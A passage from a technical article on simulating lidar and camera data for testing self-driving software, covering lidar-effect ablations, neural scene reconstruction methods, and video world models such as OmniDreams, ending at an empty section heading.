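Like a perception error model, a learned correction can go out of date, for example when a firmware update changes the threshold. Rare scenes are a bigger problem. If the recordings contain no pedestrian half hidden behind a van in fog, the network must extrapolate to predict which of the few pulses that reach the pedestrian's shoulder would come back.

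## Which missing lidar effects change detections and driving plans

Few simulators model every step from laser pulse to point cloud, so a developer has to decide which missing effects to add first. The size of an error in the point cloud doesn't reliably show how much it matters, because a small error may affect the driving software more than a large one. A better way to choose is to record a real scene, rebuild it in simulation and run the same software on both versions. *Mind the Domain Gap* points out that comparing a real street with an invented one instead mixes errors in the street, the sensor model and the network into a single score.

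The most detailed lidar experiment of this kind is in *Towards Zero Domain Gap* (2023), by researchers at the University of Toronto and Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks.

### Twenty highway scenes and their digital twins

Manivasagam and colleagues recorded twenty 20-second stretches of driving on US-101, a California highway, using a car with a long-range lidar in the centre and a medium-range one on each side. For each stretch they built a digital twin with the same road and the same vehicles in the same places, using shapes reconstructed from lidar recordings. They then simulated all three lidars with one ray per pulse.

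The driving software detects vehicles from half a second of lidar data, forecasts their movements and plans the car's path for the next five seconds. It ran open loop, on either the real or the simulated data for each recorded position.

The base simulator already used the measured angle and firing time of every laser, and it moved the traffic and the lidar during each sweep. The researchers switched these features off in turn. To study the laser pulse itself, they matched simulated points with real points from the same laser and direction, and used the real scan to correct the simulated one in four ways:

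- removing surplus points, which have no real counterpart
- adding real points that the simulation lacked
- adding the extra echoes that the long-range lidar had recorded
- moving simulated points to the distance that the real lidar had measured.

### Equal scores with different mistakes

The study judges each simulator by how closely the software's output on simulated data matches its output on real data. The simplest measure is the **difference in average precision**,

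$$\Delta AP = |AP_{\text{real}} - AP_{\text{sim}}|,$$

where human annotations supply the correct answers for both scores. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least 0.7, meaning that the area the two boxes share is at least 70% of the area they cover together.

**Detection agreement** is the average precision of the software's detections on simulated data, scored against its own detections on the real scan instead of the annotations. If the software misses a car in the real scan, it should miss the same car in simulation. A value of 1 means the two sets of detections match.

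**Plan discrepancy** is the distance between the positions the planner chooses for five seconds ahead when given real data and when given simulated data. A diagram in the paper gives the unit as metres, but the formula adds up squared distances along the whole plan, so it is safer to use the figures to compare simulators than to read them as literal distances.

Suppose a road has ten cars, and on real data the software finds cars 1 to 8. In one simulator it also finds cars 1 to 8, and in another it finds cars 3 to 10. With no false alarms, average precision is 0.8 in all three cases, so the difference from real data is zero for both simulators. But in the second simulator the software misses cars 1 and 2, which it detects on the road, and detects cars 9 and 10, which it misses on the road. If car 1 is directly ahead, the planner will behave quite differently in that simulator than on the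 road.

In the experiment, removing surplus points cut the difference in average precision from 0.047 to 0.035, but detection agreement fell slightly and plan discrepancy rose. Moving points to their real distances increased the difference in average precision to 0.052, yet detection agreement rose from 0.77 to 0.88 and plan discrepancy fell by almost half. A developer who tuned the simulator by average precision alone would have wrongly chosen the first change over the second.

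### The effects in order

| Change to the base simulator | Difference in average precision | Detection agreement | Plan discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other vehicles frozen during the sweep | 0.20 | 0.49 | 4.62 |
| Purchased 3D models for all vehicles | 0.084 | 0.68 | 3.41 |
| Evenly spaced laser beams | 0.04 | 0.73 | 3.35 |
| Surplus points removed | 0.035 | 0.75 | 3.30 |
| None | 0.047 | 0.77 | 3.22 |
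| Lidar's own motion frozen during the sweep | 0.05 | 0.77 | 3.15 |
| Extra echoes added | 0.044 | 0.79 | 2.71 |
| Missing points added | 0.046 | 0.81 | 3.21 |
| Points moved to their real distances | 0.052 | 0.88 | 1.80 |
| Surplus points removed and the others moved | 0.009 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

**The motion of other vehicles** mattered most. The frozen simulator placed each vehicle where it was at the end of the sweep, but the real lidar had scanned most of them earlier. If a 4.5-metre-long box shifts forwards by $s$ metres, its overlap with the original is $(4.5-s)/(4.5+s)$, which drops below 0.7 once $s$ exceeds 0.8 metres. A car at 30 metres per second travels that far in 26 milliseconds, about a quarter of a sweep.

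The shifts are smaller in a city, where a car travelling at 10 metres per second moves at most 1 metre per sweep. Only vehicles scanned in the first fifth of the sweep would cross the threshold. *MR-LiDAR* (2026) recorded a car with a 128-beam roadside lidar and found no detectable stretching of the car's points between 10 and 50 km/h, but a car can appear in the wrong place without being stretched.

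Freezing the lidar's own motion in simulation changed almost nothing. Manivasagam and colleagues suspect this is because the software receives sweeps already corrected for the car's movement. Software that reads uncorrected points might react more strongly.

The researchers next tested **vehicle shapes**. For each real vehicle, they chose the closest match in type and size from a library of more than 120 purchased models. In one scene the model was larger than the real car and hid a vehicle in the next lane, which the software then missed. Adding 942 cleaned-up reconstructions to the library raised detection agreement from 0.68 to 0.72, still below the base simulator. It also lowered plan discrepancy to 3.06, better than the base simulator's 3.22. The researchers guess that the mixed library had better models for the vehicles directly ahead and behind, which influence the plan most.

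**Beam angles** had a smaller effect. *A Lightweight Method for Validating Simulated LiDAR Configurations Based on Point Density* (2026) supports the finding with measurements in CARLA, though it did not run a detector. The vertical layout of the beams was a major reason why simulated objects had too many or too few points at a given distance, and a layout taken naively from the data sheet was the least accurate.

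**Extra echoes** made up only about 5% of the input points, yet adding them reduced plan discrepancy from 3.22 to 2.71. In one scene, a truck's rear wheels returned weak signals, and without the echoes the software failed to detect an object and planned an unsafe path. Adding all the missing first-return points improved detection more than the echoes did, but did not reduce plan discrepancy. Most of the detection gain came from vehicles 150 to 200 metres away, where detection agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.58. Vehicles that far away probably have little influence on the next five seconds of driving.

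Correcting distances and removing surplus points together produced the largest improvement. Removing surplus points helped only once the distances were correct. The software also tolerated missing points better than surplus points, which create false surfaces. With distances corrected, a scan that still lacked about 15% of the side lidars' points gave a plan discrepancy of 0.92, while a scan with no gaps but about 20% surplus points from those lidars gave 1.69. Beyond 150 metres, missing points did more harm than surplus points, presumably because a distant car has so few points that the detector needs all of them.

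Correcting only distance errors below 2 metres, which come from noise and slightly wrong shapes, lowered plan discrepancy to 2.47. Correcting only those above 10 metres lowered it to 2.75. An error that large can arise when a real pulse passes through a window but the simulated one stops at the glass.

### What the highway study leaves open

The best result, an agreement of 0.93, came from a scan that was close to a copy of the real one with some points missing. Every remaining point sat exactly where the real lidar had measured it, which is information no simulator has. The figure is an estimate of what better shapes and materials could achieve together, and a simulator that has to predict a new scene will do worse.

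The recordings cover one highway in ordinary weather, and the researchers left out traffic on the opposite side. The order of the effects could differ for a pedestrian beside a parked van, who moves slowly and returns few lidar points. The software also ignored the strength of each return, so the study can't show how much errors in strength matter. The researchers trained the software on both real and simulated recordings, which may have made it less sensitive to some of the simulator's faults.

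Manivasagam, Bârsan and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Towards Zero Domain Gap*, repeated the pulse experiments with two other versions of the software. One had the same design but was trained on data with added noise, and it gave almost the same order of results. The other predicts which areas of the road will be occupied, without drawing boxes, and uses only the centre lidar. Its plan discrepancy started much higher, at 15.58. Moving the points reduced it to 5.65, and also removing surplus points reduced it to 4.28. Adding only echoes left it at 15.58, so the importance of echoes depends on the software.

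The highway study used open-loop tests to guarantee that all other road users behaved identically in both versions, but such tests leave out errors that build up as the car drives. *AETHER* (2026), a closed-loop test system with simulated cameras and lidar, notes that the quality of reconstructed sensor data drops away from the recorded path. It also found that tests with replayed traffic systematically attribute collisions caused by the simulation to the planner. An effect that shifts a plan slightly in the highway study could therefore matter more, or disappear, once the car follows that plan.

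### An independent test with racing cars

Huch, Scalerandi and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich used a simpler scene in *Quantifying the LiDAR Sim-to-Real Domain Shift* (2023). They took lidar recordings of driverless racing cars on an oval track in Las Vegas and replayed the cars' GPS tracks in a simulator with a 3D model of the same car. They trained two detectors on real and on simulated scans: PointRCNN, which works on individual points, and PointPillars, which groups points into vertical columns. The scores below are average precision on real scans, averaged over five training runs.

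| Training data | PointRCNN | PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0% | 41.1% |
| Simulated | 38.2% | 13.4% |
| Simulated, with 2 cm of random distance noise | 41.6% | 18.8% |
| Simulated, with a random 20% of points removed | 37.6% | 14.1% |

Adding noise recovered about a quarter of PointRCNN's performance loss. Removing points at random did not really help, and neither did removing more points at long range to match the real distribution. Removing the right points did help in the *LiDARsim* experiment, so which points are removed evidently matters more than how many.

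Huch and colleagues also ran the detectors trained on real data on the simulated scans, which is closer to how a developer would test finished software. PointRCNN scored 62.5% in simulation and 52.0% on real scans, so a developer relying on the simulator would overestimate it. Adding noise lowered its simulated score to 52.3%. PointPillars scored only 20.7% in simulation and 41.1% on real scans, so the developer would underestimate it, and adding noise did not help. With a looser overlap threshold of 0.5, PointPillars scored about 69% on both, so it probably found the cars in simulation but placed their boxes less precisely.

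The experiment's GPS and lidar clocks were not synchronised, and in at least one frame the label sat about 0.8 metres from the car's points. Beyond 67 metres, PointRCNN scored only 16% even when trained and tested on real data. Huch and colleagues reported average precision and recall but did not compare detections car by car, so PointRCNN may have missed different cars in the two versions even though average precision matched almost perfectly after they added noise. They did not test echoes or motion during the sweep, so the top of the highway ranking has no independent check.

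### Whether the order holds for newer networks

Real and simulated scans can look alike and still produce different detections. Ali, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Assessment of LiDAR Evaluation Metrics*, found only a slight geometric difference between the two but a significant difference in a perception model's output.

Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, trained the CenterPoint detector on digital twins of two road junctions and tested it on real roadside lidar. At the density used for detection, the simulated cars measured 3.4 by 1.4 metres, compared with 4.0 by 1.8 for real cars, and had about half as many lidar points. Rebuilding the objects at their real size and density raised the average precision for cars at one junction from about 0.56 to 0.63. The twins also contained no walking pedestrians, so Chen and Kuo had to generate them.

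Their entry for a separate realism score shows how misleading an overall measure can be. Matching the number of points in each small block of space to real scans raised the score from 0.589 to 0.947. Comparing one set of real scans with another gave 0.949. Only about 29% of the submitted points came from the twin, and the rest were random points within each block. The score measured where points lay across the whole junction, so the random points did not have to form a realistic car.

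These results support ranking vehicle shapes high, but for training on fixed roadside sensors. CenterPoint also dates from 2021, so its results are weak evidence about newer designs. *SaLF* (Chen, Haines and colleagues, 2025), from Waabi and the University of Toronto, reports a smaller gap in perception, prediction and planning with a faster way of reconstructing scenes. It compares complete rendering methods, so it does not show how a missing echo or a frozen vehicle would affect the same software.

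None of these newer studies switches single lidar effects on and off for one trained system, so the full ranking of effects still rests on software from 2023. Part of that ranking should hold for any network. A vehicle frozen 2 metres from its real position will shift the box of any accurate detector, and an oversized 3D model will hide objects behind it. How much echoes help and surplus points hurt is less certain, because both depend on how a network weighs a few unusual points.

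Repeating the experiment used to require private data, since Manivasagam and colleagues knew of no public dataset with echo records, exact laser angles and the time of every point. *DrivIng* (2026) now provides driving recordings and a CARLA copy of the whole route, covering 6 by 4 kilometres. It places substitute vehicle models at the real vehicles' coordinates, so a researcher testing lidar effects with it would first have to correct the models' shapes, or the mismatch with the real vehicles could mask the smaller effects.

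## Scenes reconstructed from recorded drives

In the digital twins of highways and junctions, the 3D models did not match the real vehicles. A developer can avoid this mismatch by fitting the whole scene, including the vehicles, to recordings of a real drive. Fitting requires the camera images, each camera's position and direction at every moment, and usually lidar points and boxes that mark the moving objects. It produces a 3D scene that a renderer can show from positions the car never occupied.

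### Radiance fields

A neural radiance field (NeRF) stores the scene in a neural network. For any point in space, the network gives a density $\sigma$, which describes how strongly the point blocks light, and a colour $c$, which may depend on the viewing direction. To draw a pixel, the renderer samples points along the line of sight and adds up their colours:

$$C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j), \qquad \alpha_i = 1 - e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}.$$

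Here $\delta_i$ is the spacing between samples, $\alpha_i$ is the opacity of sample $i$, and the product is the share of light from sample $i$ that gets past the samples in front of it. If a line of sight crosses haze ($\alpha = 0.1$), then a van's paint ($\alpha = 0.9$), then a solid wall, the pixel's colour is 10% haze, 81% van and 9% wall.

At first, the network gives meaningless colours. The program renders pixels whose true colours the cameras recorded, measures the error and adjusts the network to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. A surface at the wrong distance can match one image but usually not the images taken from other positions, so the density gradually settles in the right place without anyone having to supply the van's shape.

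UniSim applied the method to driving. It modelled the static background, the moving vehicles and the sky separately, and rendered front-camera images and spinning-lidar points from the same scene. NeuRAD then covered a full ring of cameras and modelled the sensors more closely. Both are slow because the renderer must run a network for many samples along every line of sight.

### Gaussian splatting

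Gaussian splatting keeps the blending sum but replaces the network with a list of soft-edged blobs, often millions of them. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, write the opacity of a blob at a point $x$ as

$$G(x) = o\,\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right), \qquad \Sigma = R\,S\,S^T R^T,$$

where $\mu$ is the blob's centre and $o$ its peak opacity. $S$ stretches the blob along three axes and $R$ rotates it, so one blob can be long and flat like a piece of lane marking or tall and thin like a pole.

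*SplatAD* (2024), from the Swedish company Zenseact and Chalmers University of Technology, fits and draws the blobs as follows:

1. It places a blob at each of many lidar points, coloured from the nearest camera image, and scatters further blobs at random, including beyond the lidar's range.
2. For each recorded image, it flattens every visible blob into an ellipse. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a blob 5 centimetres in radius covers 5 pixels at 10 metres and 1 pixel at 50.
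3. It divides the image into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, lists the blobs that touch each tile and sorts them by distance.
4. It blends them at each pixel with the same sum as a NeRF, except that $\alpha_i$ now depends on how close the pixel lies to the centre of the ellipse.
5. It compares the result with the recorded image and adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes, opacities and colours.

SplatAD reconstructs a scene in 30,000 training steps, which take about an hour on one graphics processor. It renders images more than ten times as fast as NeuRAD.

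The three methods also differ in accuracy. *SplatAD* compares them on ten sequences from the public PandaSet recordings, fitting on every other frame and testing on the rest. The pixel errors below are converted from the published signal-to-noise ratios and given as a share of the full brightness range.

| Method | Typical pixel error | Typical error in lidar strength | Lidar returns and drops predicted correctly |
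|---|---|---|---|
| UniSim | 7.0% | 0.086 | not modelled |
| NeuRAD | 5.1% | 0.063 | 96.2% |
| SplatAD | 4.6% | 0.059 | 96.7% |

The UniSim figures come from a reimplementation because the original code isn't public. Most pulses return, so a model that never dropped a point would also score well on ray-drop accuracy. More importantly, every test frame lies between two frames used for fitting, so the comparison doesn't test views away from the recorded path.

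### Separate models for moving objects

A car that moves during the recording would appear as a smear if it were modeled as part of the static street. UniSim, NeuRAD and SplatAD therefore give each moving object its own model inside a 3D box. To draw a given moment, the renderer moves each box to its position at that time and blends the objects with the street. A developer can also move a box elsewhere, delete it or replace its contents.

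The boxes usually come from automatic tracking and contain errors, so the fit also corrects their positions. Zhou and colleagues constrain each vehicle to move only in the direction it faces and to change its speed and turning rate smoothly. Differences in timing between sensors also shift a vehicle's apparent position. If a camera takes its picture 30 milliseconds after the lidar scans a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the car is 0.9 metres farther along in the image.

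*Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, a report by NVIDIA and the Chinese car maker Li Auto, describes NVIDIA's reconstruction system, NuRec. The system uses separate groups of blobs for the background, the road surface, rigid vehicles and pedestrians, and wraps a picture of the sky around the scene. In one example, a fast vehicle broke apart in the reconstruction until NuRec placed it separately for each sensor's timestamp.

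### Drawing a lidar from the same blobs

To draw a lidar sweep, SplatAD describes each blob by its direction and distance from the sensor instead of its position in an image. It uses the real angle and firing time of every laser and shifts the blobs to allow for movement during the sweep. For each pulse, it blends numbers stored with the blobs, and a small network predicts the return strength and the probability of ray drop from the result.

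SplatAD uses a different rule for distance, taking the point at which more than half of the light has been blocked. Suppose a pulse passes the edge of a parked car 50 metres away, where the blobs have an opacity of 60%, and a solid wall stands 6 metres behind. SplatAD gives 50 metres, while averaging the distances would give 52.4 metres, a point in empty air. Using the average doubled the typical mismatch between simulated and real point clouds, from 2.4 to 4.9.

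SplatAD gives one distance per pulse, so it leaves out the wall's echo. Such extra echoes affected the driving plans in the highway study.

NuRec's default settings simplify ray drop further. The renderer removes every pulse whose drop probability exceeds 0.5. If each of 100 pulses that hit a dark coat has a 40% chance of dropping out, a real lidar returns about 60 points, but NuRec returns all 100. If the chance is 60%, a real lidar returns about 40 points and NuRec returns none. Another filter removes points where a pulse crosses blobs at very different distances, which cleans up the edges of objects but also removes the false points that real lidars produce there. Users can adjust these thresholds, but they can't simulate a lidar other than the one that made the recording.

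### How the camera gets into the scene

Basic Gaussian splatting assumes a pinhole camera. Straightening fisheye images to fit this discards many pixels at the edges, so NuRec applies the lens distortion during rendering. SplatAD simulates a rolling shutter by giving each blob a velocity across the image and shifting it according to when the camera reads each row. For the lamp post that crossed a side camera's image at 6,700 pixels per second, this moves the top and bottom by 67 pixels in opposite directions. Leaving out the correction barely changed the average image score but damaged thin structures.

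Exposure and white balance vary between cameras and from frame to frame. Without a correction, the fit would have to explain a brightness change by altering the street. Zhou and colleagues therefore let the program fit a colour transformation for each camera view,

$$\tilde{C} = A\,C + b,$$

where $A$ is a 3 × 3 matrix and $b$ adds a constant to each colour channel. The blobs then keep one consistent colour while $A$ and $b$ absorb the camera's adjustments.

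The transformation can't recover information the camera didn't record. If a headlamp saturates at level 255, the scene stores that value instead of the lamp's true brightness. Halving the exposure in simulation would then turn the lamp grey, although a real camera would probably still record it as white. The fit also averages away most random noise because it combines many frames. A reconstructed night scene therefore needs a separate noise model before it can be used to test perception at a darker exposure.

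### A lane change of three metres

The cameras on a recording car all follow nearly the same path, so many incorrect reconstructions can match the images. Suppose a lane marking lies 20 metres ahead of a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road. The reconstruction could place the marking 0.3 metres below the road and 24.3 metres ahead, on the same line of sight, and it would still appear in the correct pixel.

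If the simulated car changes lanes and the camera moves 3 metres to the left, then with a focal length of 1,000 pixels the marking should shift by 150 pixels, but the blob shifts by only 123. The marking appears about half a metre out of place. Neighbouring blobs have different errors, so a straight line becomes wavy or breaks up.

Frames from farther along the road should reveal the error, but it can stay hidden if the fit uses different blobs for different frames. Zhou and colleagues found that comparing rendered distances with known ones didn't solve the problem either, because the distances of misplaced blobs can still average to the right value.

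*SplatAD* measured how image quality declines away from the recorded path, using a score that compares the statistics of simulated and real images (lower is better). SplatAD's score rose from 276 on the path to 521 after a 2-metre shift and 647 after 3 metres, while NeuRAD's rose from 377 to 541 and 629. SplatAD was clearly better on the path but slightly worse at 3 metres, a full lane's distance, so scores on held-out frames from the recorded drive are a poor basis for choosing a method for closed-loop tests.

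A new position also reveals surfaces that were hidden from the recording cameras. Suppose a parked van stands to the right, with its near side 1.5 metres from the car's path and its far end 15 metres ahead. Five metres beyond the van, the recorded camera sees the ground up to 2 metres to the right of its path. From 3 metres farther left, it would see up to 3 metres. The pavement in that extra strip is easy to reconstruct because the recording car saw it after passing the van. But the van hid any pedestrian who stood there earlier. A simulated car that moves left early should see the pedestrian sooner, but the scene shows an empty strip unless someone extends the pedestrian's track back in time.

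The far sides of other vehicles are often missing too. HUGSIM can insert any of more than 100 vehicles reconstructed from photographs taken from all sides. NuRec can generate a complete 3D object from one or more images in the recording, so the model has to predict the unseen side.

### Lighting, reflections and people

The colours of the blobs include the light that fell on the street during the recording. If a developer removes a parked van, its shadow stays on the road. An inserted van has no shadow, so it seems to float. Zhou and colleagues place flat, dark blobs beneath inserted vehicles, as if the sun were directly overhead. This looks plausible in many scenes but is wrong on a winter afternoon, when the sun is low and a van's shadow could cover a pedestrian beside it.

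Traffic lights and brake lights change during a recording, and a basic reconstruction blurs their states together or keeps only one. NuRec lets their colours vary with time. In a closed-loop test, a car that drives more slowly than the original may still be driving when the recording ends. The developer then has to set the positions of other road users, and the lights stop changing because the timestamp is fixed.

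Reflections on a road shift when the camera moves. In the earlier example of headlights on a wet road, the reflection of the oncoming lamp lay 26.7 metres ahead. If the camera moves 3 metres left, the reflection should move 1 metre left. Blobs can change colour with viewing direction, but the recording contains no views from the next lane to fit that change. Fitting can also reproduce the reflection as a bright lamp below the road, which would move correctly, but methods that force road blobs to lie flat rule this out.

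Pedestrians change shape as they walk. NeuRAD and SplatAD treat every moving object as rigid, so they have to fit one body shape to different leg positions. OmniRe, another splatting method, uses a jointed body model, which requires estimating each person's pose from the images. NuRec represents pedestrians with a group of deformable blobs. But a recording of someone walking doesn't show how that person would stop or jump back if the simulated car braked late.

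### Repairs, and what they may invent

Physical constraints fix some errors without adding new content. Zhou and colleagues force road blobs within a short stretch to have nearly equal heights. This greatly reduces lane distortion while still allowing for slopes. NuRec starts its road blobs on a surface built from lidar points and penalises those that rise or tilt. Li Auto also creates extra training views by projecting its lidar points and camera images into positions beside the path.

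Diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into realistic images, can also replace the remaining blur and holes with plausible detail. NVIDIA's *How to Enhance 3D Gaussian Reconstruction Quality for Simulation* describes one called Fixer, which repairs images rendered from new viewpoints. A newer model, Harmonizer, also adds shadows to inserted objects. Li Auto instead uses a diffusion model during fitting, to complete vehicles and pedestrians that the cameras captured only partly.

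The repaired image looks better, but the added detail comes from the model's training data. In the strip beyond the van, the model would most likely fill in empty pavement, whether or not someone stood there. A smeared dashed line could become solid, and a pedestrian's faint, blurred shoulder could disappear or become sharper than the real camera would have recorded it. Such changes would alter the cues that a test of a half-hidden pedestrian depends on. When a model repairs each frame separately, details may also change between frames.

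NVIDIA says Harmonizer usually lowers scores for image quality and for tasks such as object detection, despite its visible benefits. It suggests that differences in lens distortion and image processing may be one cause, and reports that further training on at least 3,000 image pairs from the target cameras can solve the problem. The extra training helps the model imitate a particular camera, but it can't supply information about objects the camera missed.

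### How detectors react to reconstructed images

In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024), Lindström, Hess and colleagues tested whether perception networks respond to reconstructed images as they do to real ones. They fitted NeuRAD to nuScenes recordings and rendered images held out of the fit. They used 111 daytime scenes without heavy rain, because no reconstruction method for driving could handle lens flare or water spray.

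They tested three camera-based 3D object detectors and MapTRv2, a network that finds lane dividers, road edges and crossings. They then fine-tuned each network by continuing its training with some reconstructed images mixed in. The scores are mean average precision, in per cent.

| Network | Real images | Reconstructed images | Real images, after fine-tuning | Reconstructed images, after fine-tuning |
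|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (one image at a time) | 32.2 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 23.5 |
| PETR (all cameras together) | 38.6 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 29.3 |
| BEVFormer (builds a view from above) | 38.4 | 29.1 | 38.5 | 31.7 |
| MapTRv2 (road layout) | 64.5 | 54.0 | 64.9 | 56.0 |

On the same images, FCOS3D lost more than half its score and BEVFormer lost about a quarter, so the size of the reality gap depends heavily on the network. Detection agreement between real and rendered images was 46% for FCOS3D and 77% for BEVFormer. Fine-tuning raised these figures to 59% and 79%.

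Lindström and colleagues also trained a network to add NeRF-like flaws to ordinary photographs, which takes much less computation than reconstructing more scenes. Fine-tuning on these images raised BEVFormer's score on reconstructed images to 33.0. But PETR's score on real images fell from 38.6 to 31.4, a large drop to accept for a better match in simulation.

Fine-tuning a network for the simulator also changes the software under test. If the car runs the original version, the developer has tested a different network from the one on the road. For the tests to apply, the car must run the fine-tuned version, so that version's performance on real images matters as much as the narrower gap between simulation and reality.

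Lindström and colleagues compared BEVFormer's detection agreement with four common image measures, sequence by sequence. Without fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.5 for PSNR and SSIM, which compare pixels and local structure with the real image. It was −0.66 for LPIPS, which compares features that a neural network extracts, and −0.67 for FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Lower LPIPS and FID scores are better. FID is useful because it doesn't need a real image from the same position. But a correlation of −0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in agreement, so a good FID score can't replace testing the network itself.

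Agreement fell further when Lindström and colleagues moved the cameras sideways from the recorded path. They did this in scenes they had checked by hand, using versions fine-tuned on the artificially flawed photographs.

| Sideways shift | FID | Agreement, BEVFormer | Agreement, FCOS3D | Average precision, MapTRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 77.4% | 61.6% | 59.2% |
| 1 metre | 77.0 | 68.3% | 42.6% | 51.5% |
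| 2 metres | 95.7 | 59.5% | 39.7% | 39.6% |

No real images exist from the shifted positions, so agreement here means a match with detections from the original position, adjusted for the shift. Some of the loss would also occur with a real camera, because moving sideways can hide a car. Some occurs because the networks had little training on such views. When the simulated car straddled the road edge, MapTRv2 still drew the edge beside the car. On a version of the test with separate training and test areas, training on views rotated by various angles raised MapTRv2's score on images turned by 90 degrees from 5.2% to 17.3%.

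The size of these gaps is specific to NeuRAD and networks from the same period, and newer methods render sharper images. But *SplatAD*'s scores at 3 metres from the recorded path give little reason to think that better images on the path had solved the problem of rendering views to the side of it.

### AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Cam2Sim

NVIDIA released AlpaSim, an open-source platform for closed-loop tests, in October 2025. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* describes it as a set of modules that simulate sensor data, vehicle dynamics and traffic. NuRec renders the camera images for each new position of the car. CARLA can also use NuRec scenes, so developers can add synthetic objects to a recorded street.

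NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* ranks driving software on private scenes. According to *Lao Siji*, a run scores zero if the car leaves the route corridor by 4 metres or more. This rule limits how far the views can shift from the recording, but 4 metres is twice the largest shift that Lindström and colleagues tested.

NuRec normally takes about 75 minutes to fit a scene. *Instant NuRec* (2026) replaces the fit with a network, trained on about 40,000 recorded clips, that predicts all the blobs in about 1.5 seconds. To check whether this changes test results, NVIDIA ran five versions of driving software through 140 scenes, six times each, with both kinds of reconstruction. The versions ranked in the same order by collisions and departures from the road with either kind.

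Three of the five were versions of one model with different numbers of cameras, and both reconstructions came from the same recordings. The result is therefore better evidence for the shortcut than for the realism of either reconstruction. *Instant NuRec* also represents each blob's motion by its positions at three points in time, joined by straight lines, which is too coarse for a pedestrian's swinging legs. It renders only camera images, and a companion system handles lidar.

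HUGSIM, a simulator by Zhou and colleagues, has over 400 test scenarios built from more than 70 recorded sequences. Other vehicles can replay their recorded movements, follow the traffic or try to hit the test car. HUGSIM detects collisions with buildings and fences by counting the blobs inside the test car's outline, excluding the road and nearly transparent blobs. A stray blob floating over the street could therefore register as a false collision, so Zhou and colleagues removed such blobs by changing how the fit assigns labels such as "car" or "tree".

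*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) makes a rare comparison between simulation and a real car. The team recorded a 450-metre residential street in Munich, rebuilt its road and parked vehicles in CARLA, and fitted blobs to the camera images. A simple network then steered at a fixed 20 km/h, three times on the real street, three times in simulation with CARLA's own images, and three times in simulation with images drawn from the blobs. It completed every run on the real street and every run with the blob images. With CARLA's images, it left the road or crashed after about a fifth of the route every time.

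The simulated car was nevertheless outside the corridor of the real runs for 67% of the route, by an average of half a metre when it was outside. That is a large error on a street narrowed by parked cars, and a count of completed runs would not have shown it. The test also covered only one street and an old, steering-only design, with no moving road users. Jannussi and colleagues plan to add moving objects.

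*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) argues that reconstructed scenes are hard to extend beyond the area the cameras recorded or to show under substantially different conditions, such as a storm on a street recorded in sunshine. NVIDIA therefore developed OmniDreams, a video model that generates the camera images without a reconstructed scene.

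## Sensor data generated by video models

OmniDreams is a world model, here meaning a learned generator that predicts future sensor data from past data and the car's actions. Its neural network, trained on millions of video clips, produces each new image directly, without a 3D scene. A parked van therefore keeps its shape and place from one image to the next only if the network draws it consistently.

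### From noise to a street

Video has too many pixels for a network to process one by one, so an encoder compresses it first. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a general-purpose family of world models, the encoder turns each block of 32 by 32 pixels over four frames into one token, which is a list of numbers. Four frames of 704 by 1,280 pixels therefore become 880 tokens. A decoder later turns the tokens back into pixels, but small details can be lost in the compression. For example, if 10 centimetres of a pedestrian's shoulder show past a van 20 metres away, a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels records a strip 5 pixels wide, less than a sixth of a block's width.

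The network learns to generate by removing noise. In the version that *NVIDIA OmniDreams* describes, training mixes a compressed clip $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon,$$

and the network learns to predict the difference $v = \epsilon - x$ from the mixture. A correct prediction gives back the clip, since $x = x_t - t\,v$. To generate new video, the program starts from pure noise ($t = 1$). Almost any street could lie behind pure noise, so the first prediction is a blurred average of many. The program therefore removes the noise in steps and predicts again after each one.

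Extra inputs determine which street appears. OmniDreams uses four:

- one real image from the start of the drive
- a text description of the weather, light and time of day
- the most recent frames, which the model generated itself
- a line drawing for each new frame, with lane markings, signs and shaded boxes for road users, as they would appear from the car's new position.

The video model receives the car's actions through the drawing. When the car brakes, the simulator calculates its new position and redraws the lines and boxes as seen from there. Geometry sets the positions, and the network fills in the appearance. For the pedestrian behind the van, the box sets the position and size but not the clothes, the posture or which part of the body shows first.

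Cosmos 3 can also take the car's motion directly. If the matrix $T_t$ holds the car's position and direction at step $t$, the network receives the change

$$\Delta T_t = T_{t-1}^{-1}\,T_t,$$

and has to work out for itself how that movement shifts the street in the image.

### Committing to half a second

Many of these models generate several frames at once. The single-camera version of OmniDreams produces 8 frames at a time, which is 0.27 seconds of driving at 30 frames a second, and the four-camera version produces 16, or 0.53 seconds. The model needs the drawings for all of these frames before it starts, so the simulator has to fix the movements of the car and everyone else for that period in advance.

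If the pedestrian steps out in the first frame of a 16-frame chunk while the car is travelling at 17 mph, the car can't respond until the next chunk begins, and by then it has covered 4 metres. Hard braking from 17 to 6 mph takes only 3.6 metres, so software that makes ten decisions a second on the road could fail this test because of the simulator.

NVIDIA considered two ways to generate images in chunks. In "post-fetch" generation, the driving software keeps making decisions through the chunk without new images, and the simulator requests the images afterwards. This puts events out of order and requires software that tolerates images lagging behind the car's position. AlpaSim instead uses "pre-fetch" generation. The software commits to a path for the whole chunk, the model generates the images for that path, and the simulator releases each one when a camera would have taken it. The software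 therefore replans every 533 milliseconds, compared with every 100 milliseconds in the usual AlpaSim protocol.

Smaller chunks would reduce the problem, and NVIDIA names single-frame generation as a goal. *ZYT-World* (2026) already aims to let the car act at every time step. On two measures of image similarity, its fast version keeps more than 90% of the score of the slower model it learned from, but this compares it with another generator, not with a camera.

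### OmniDreams in AlpaSim

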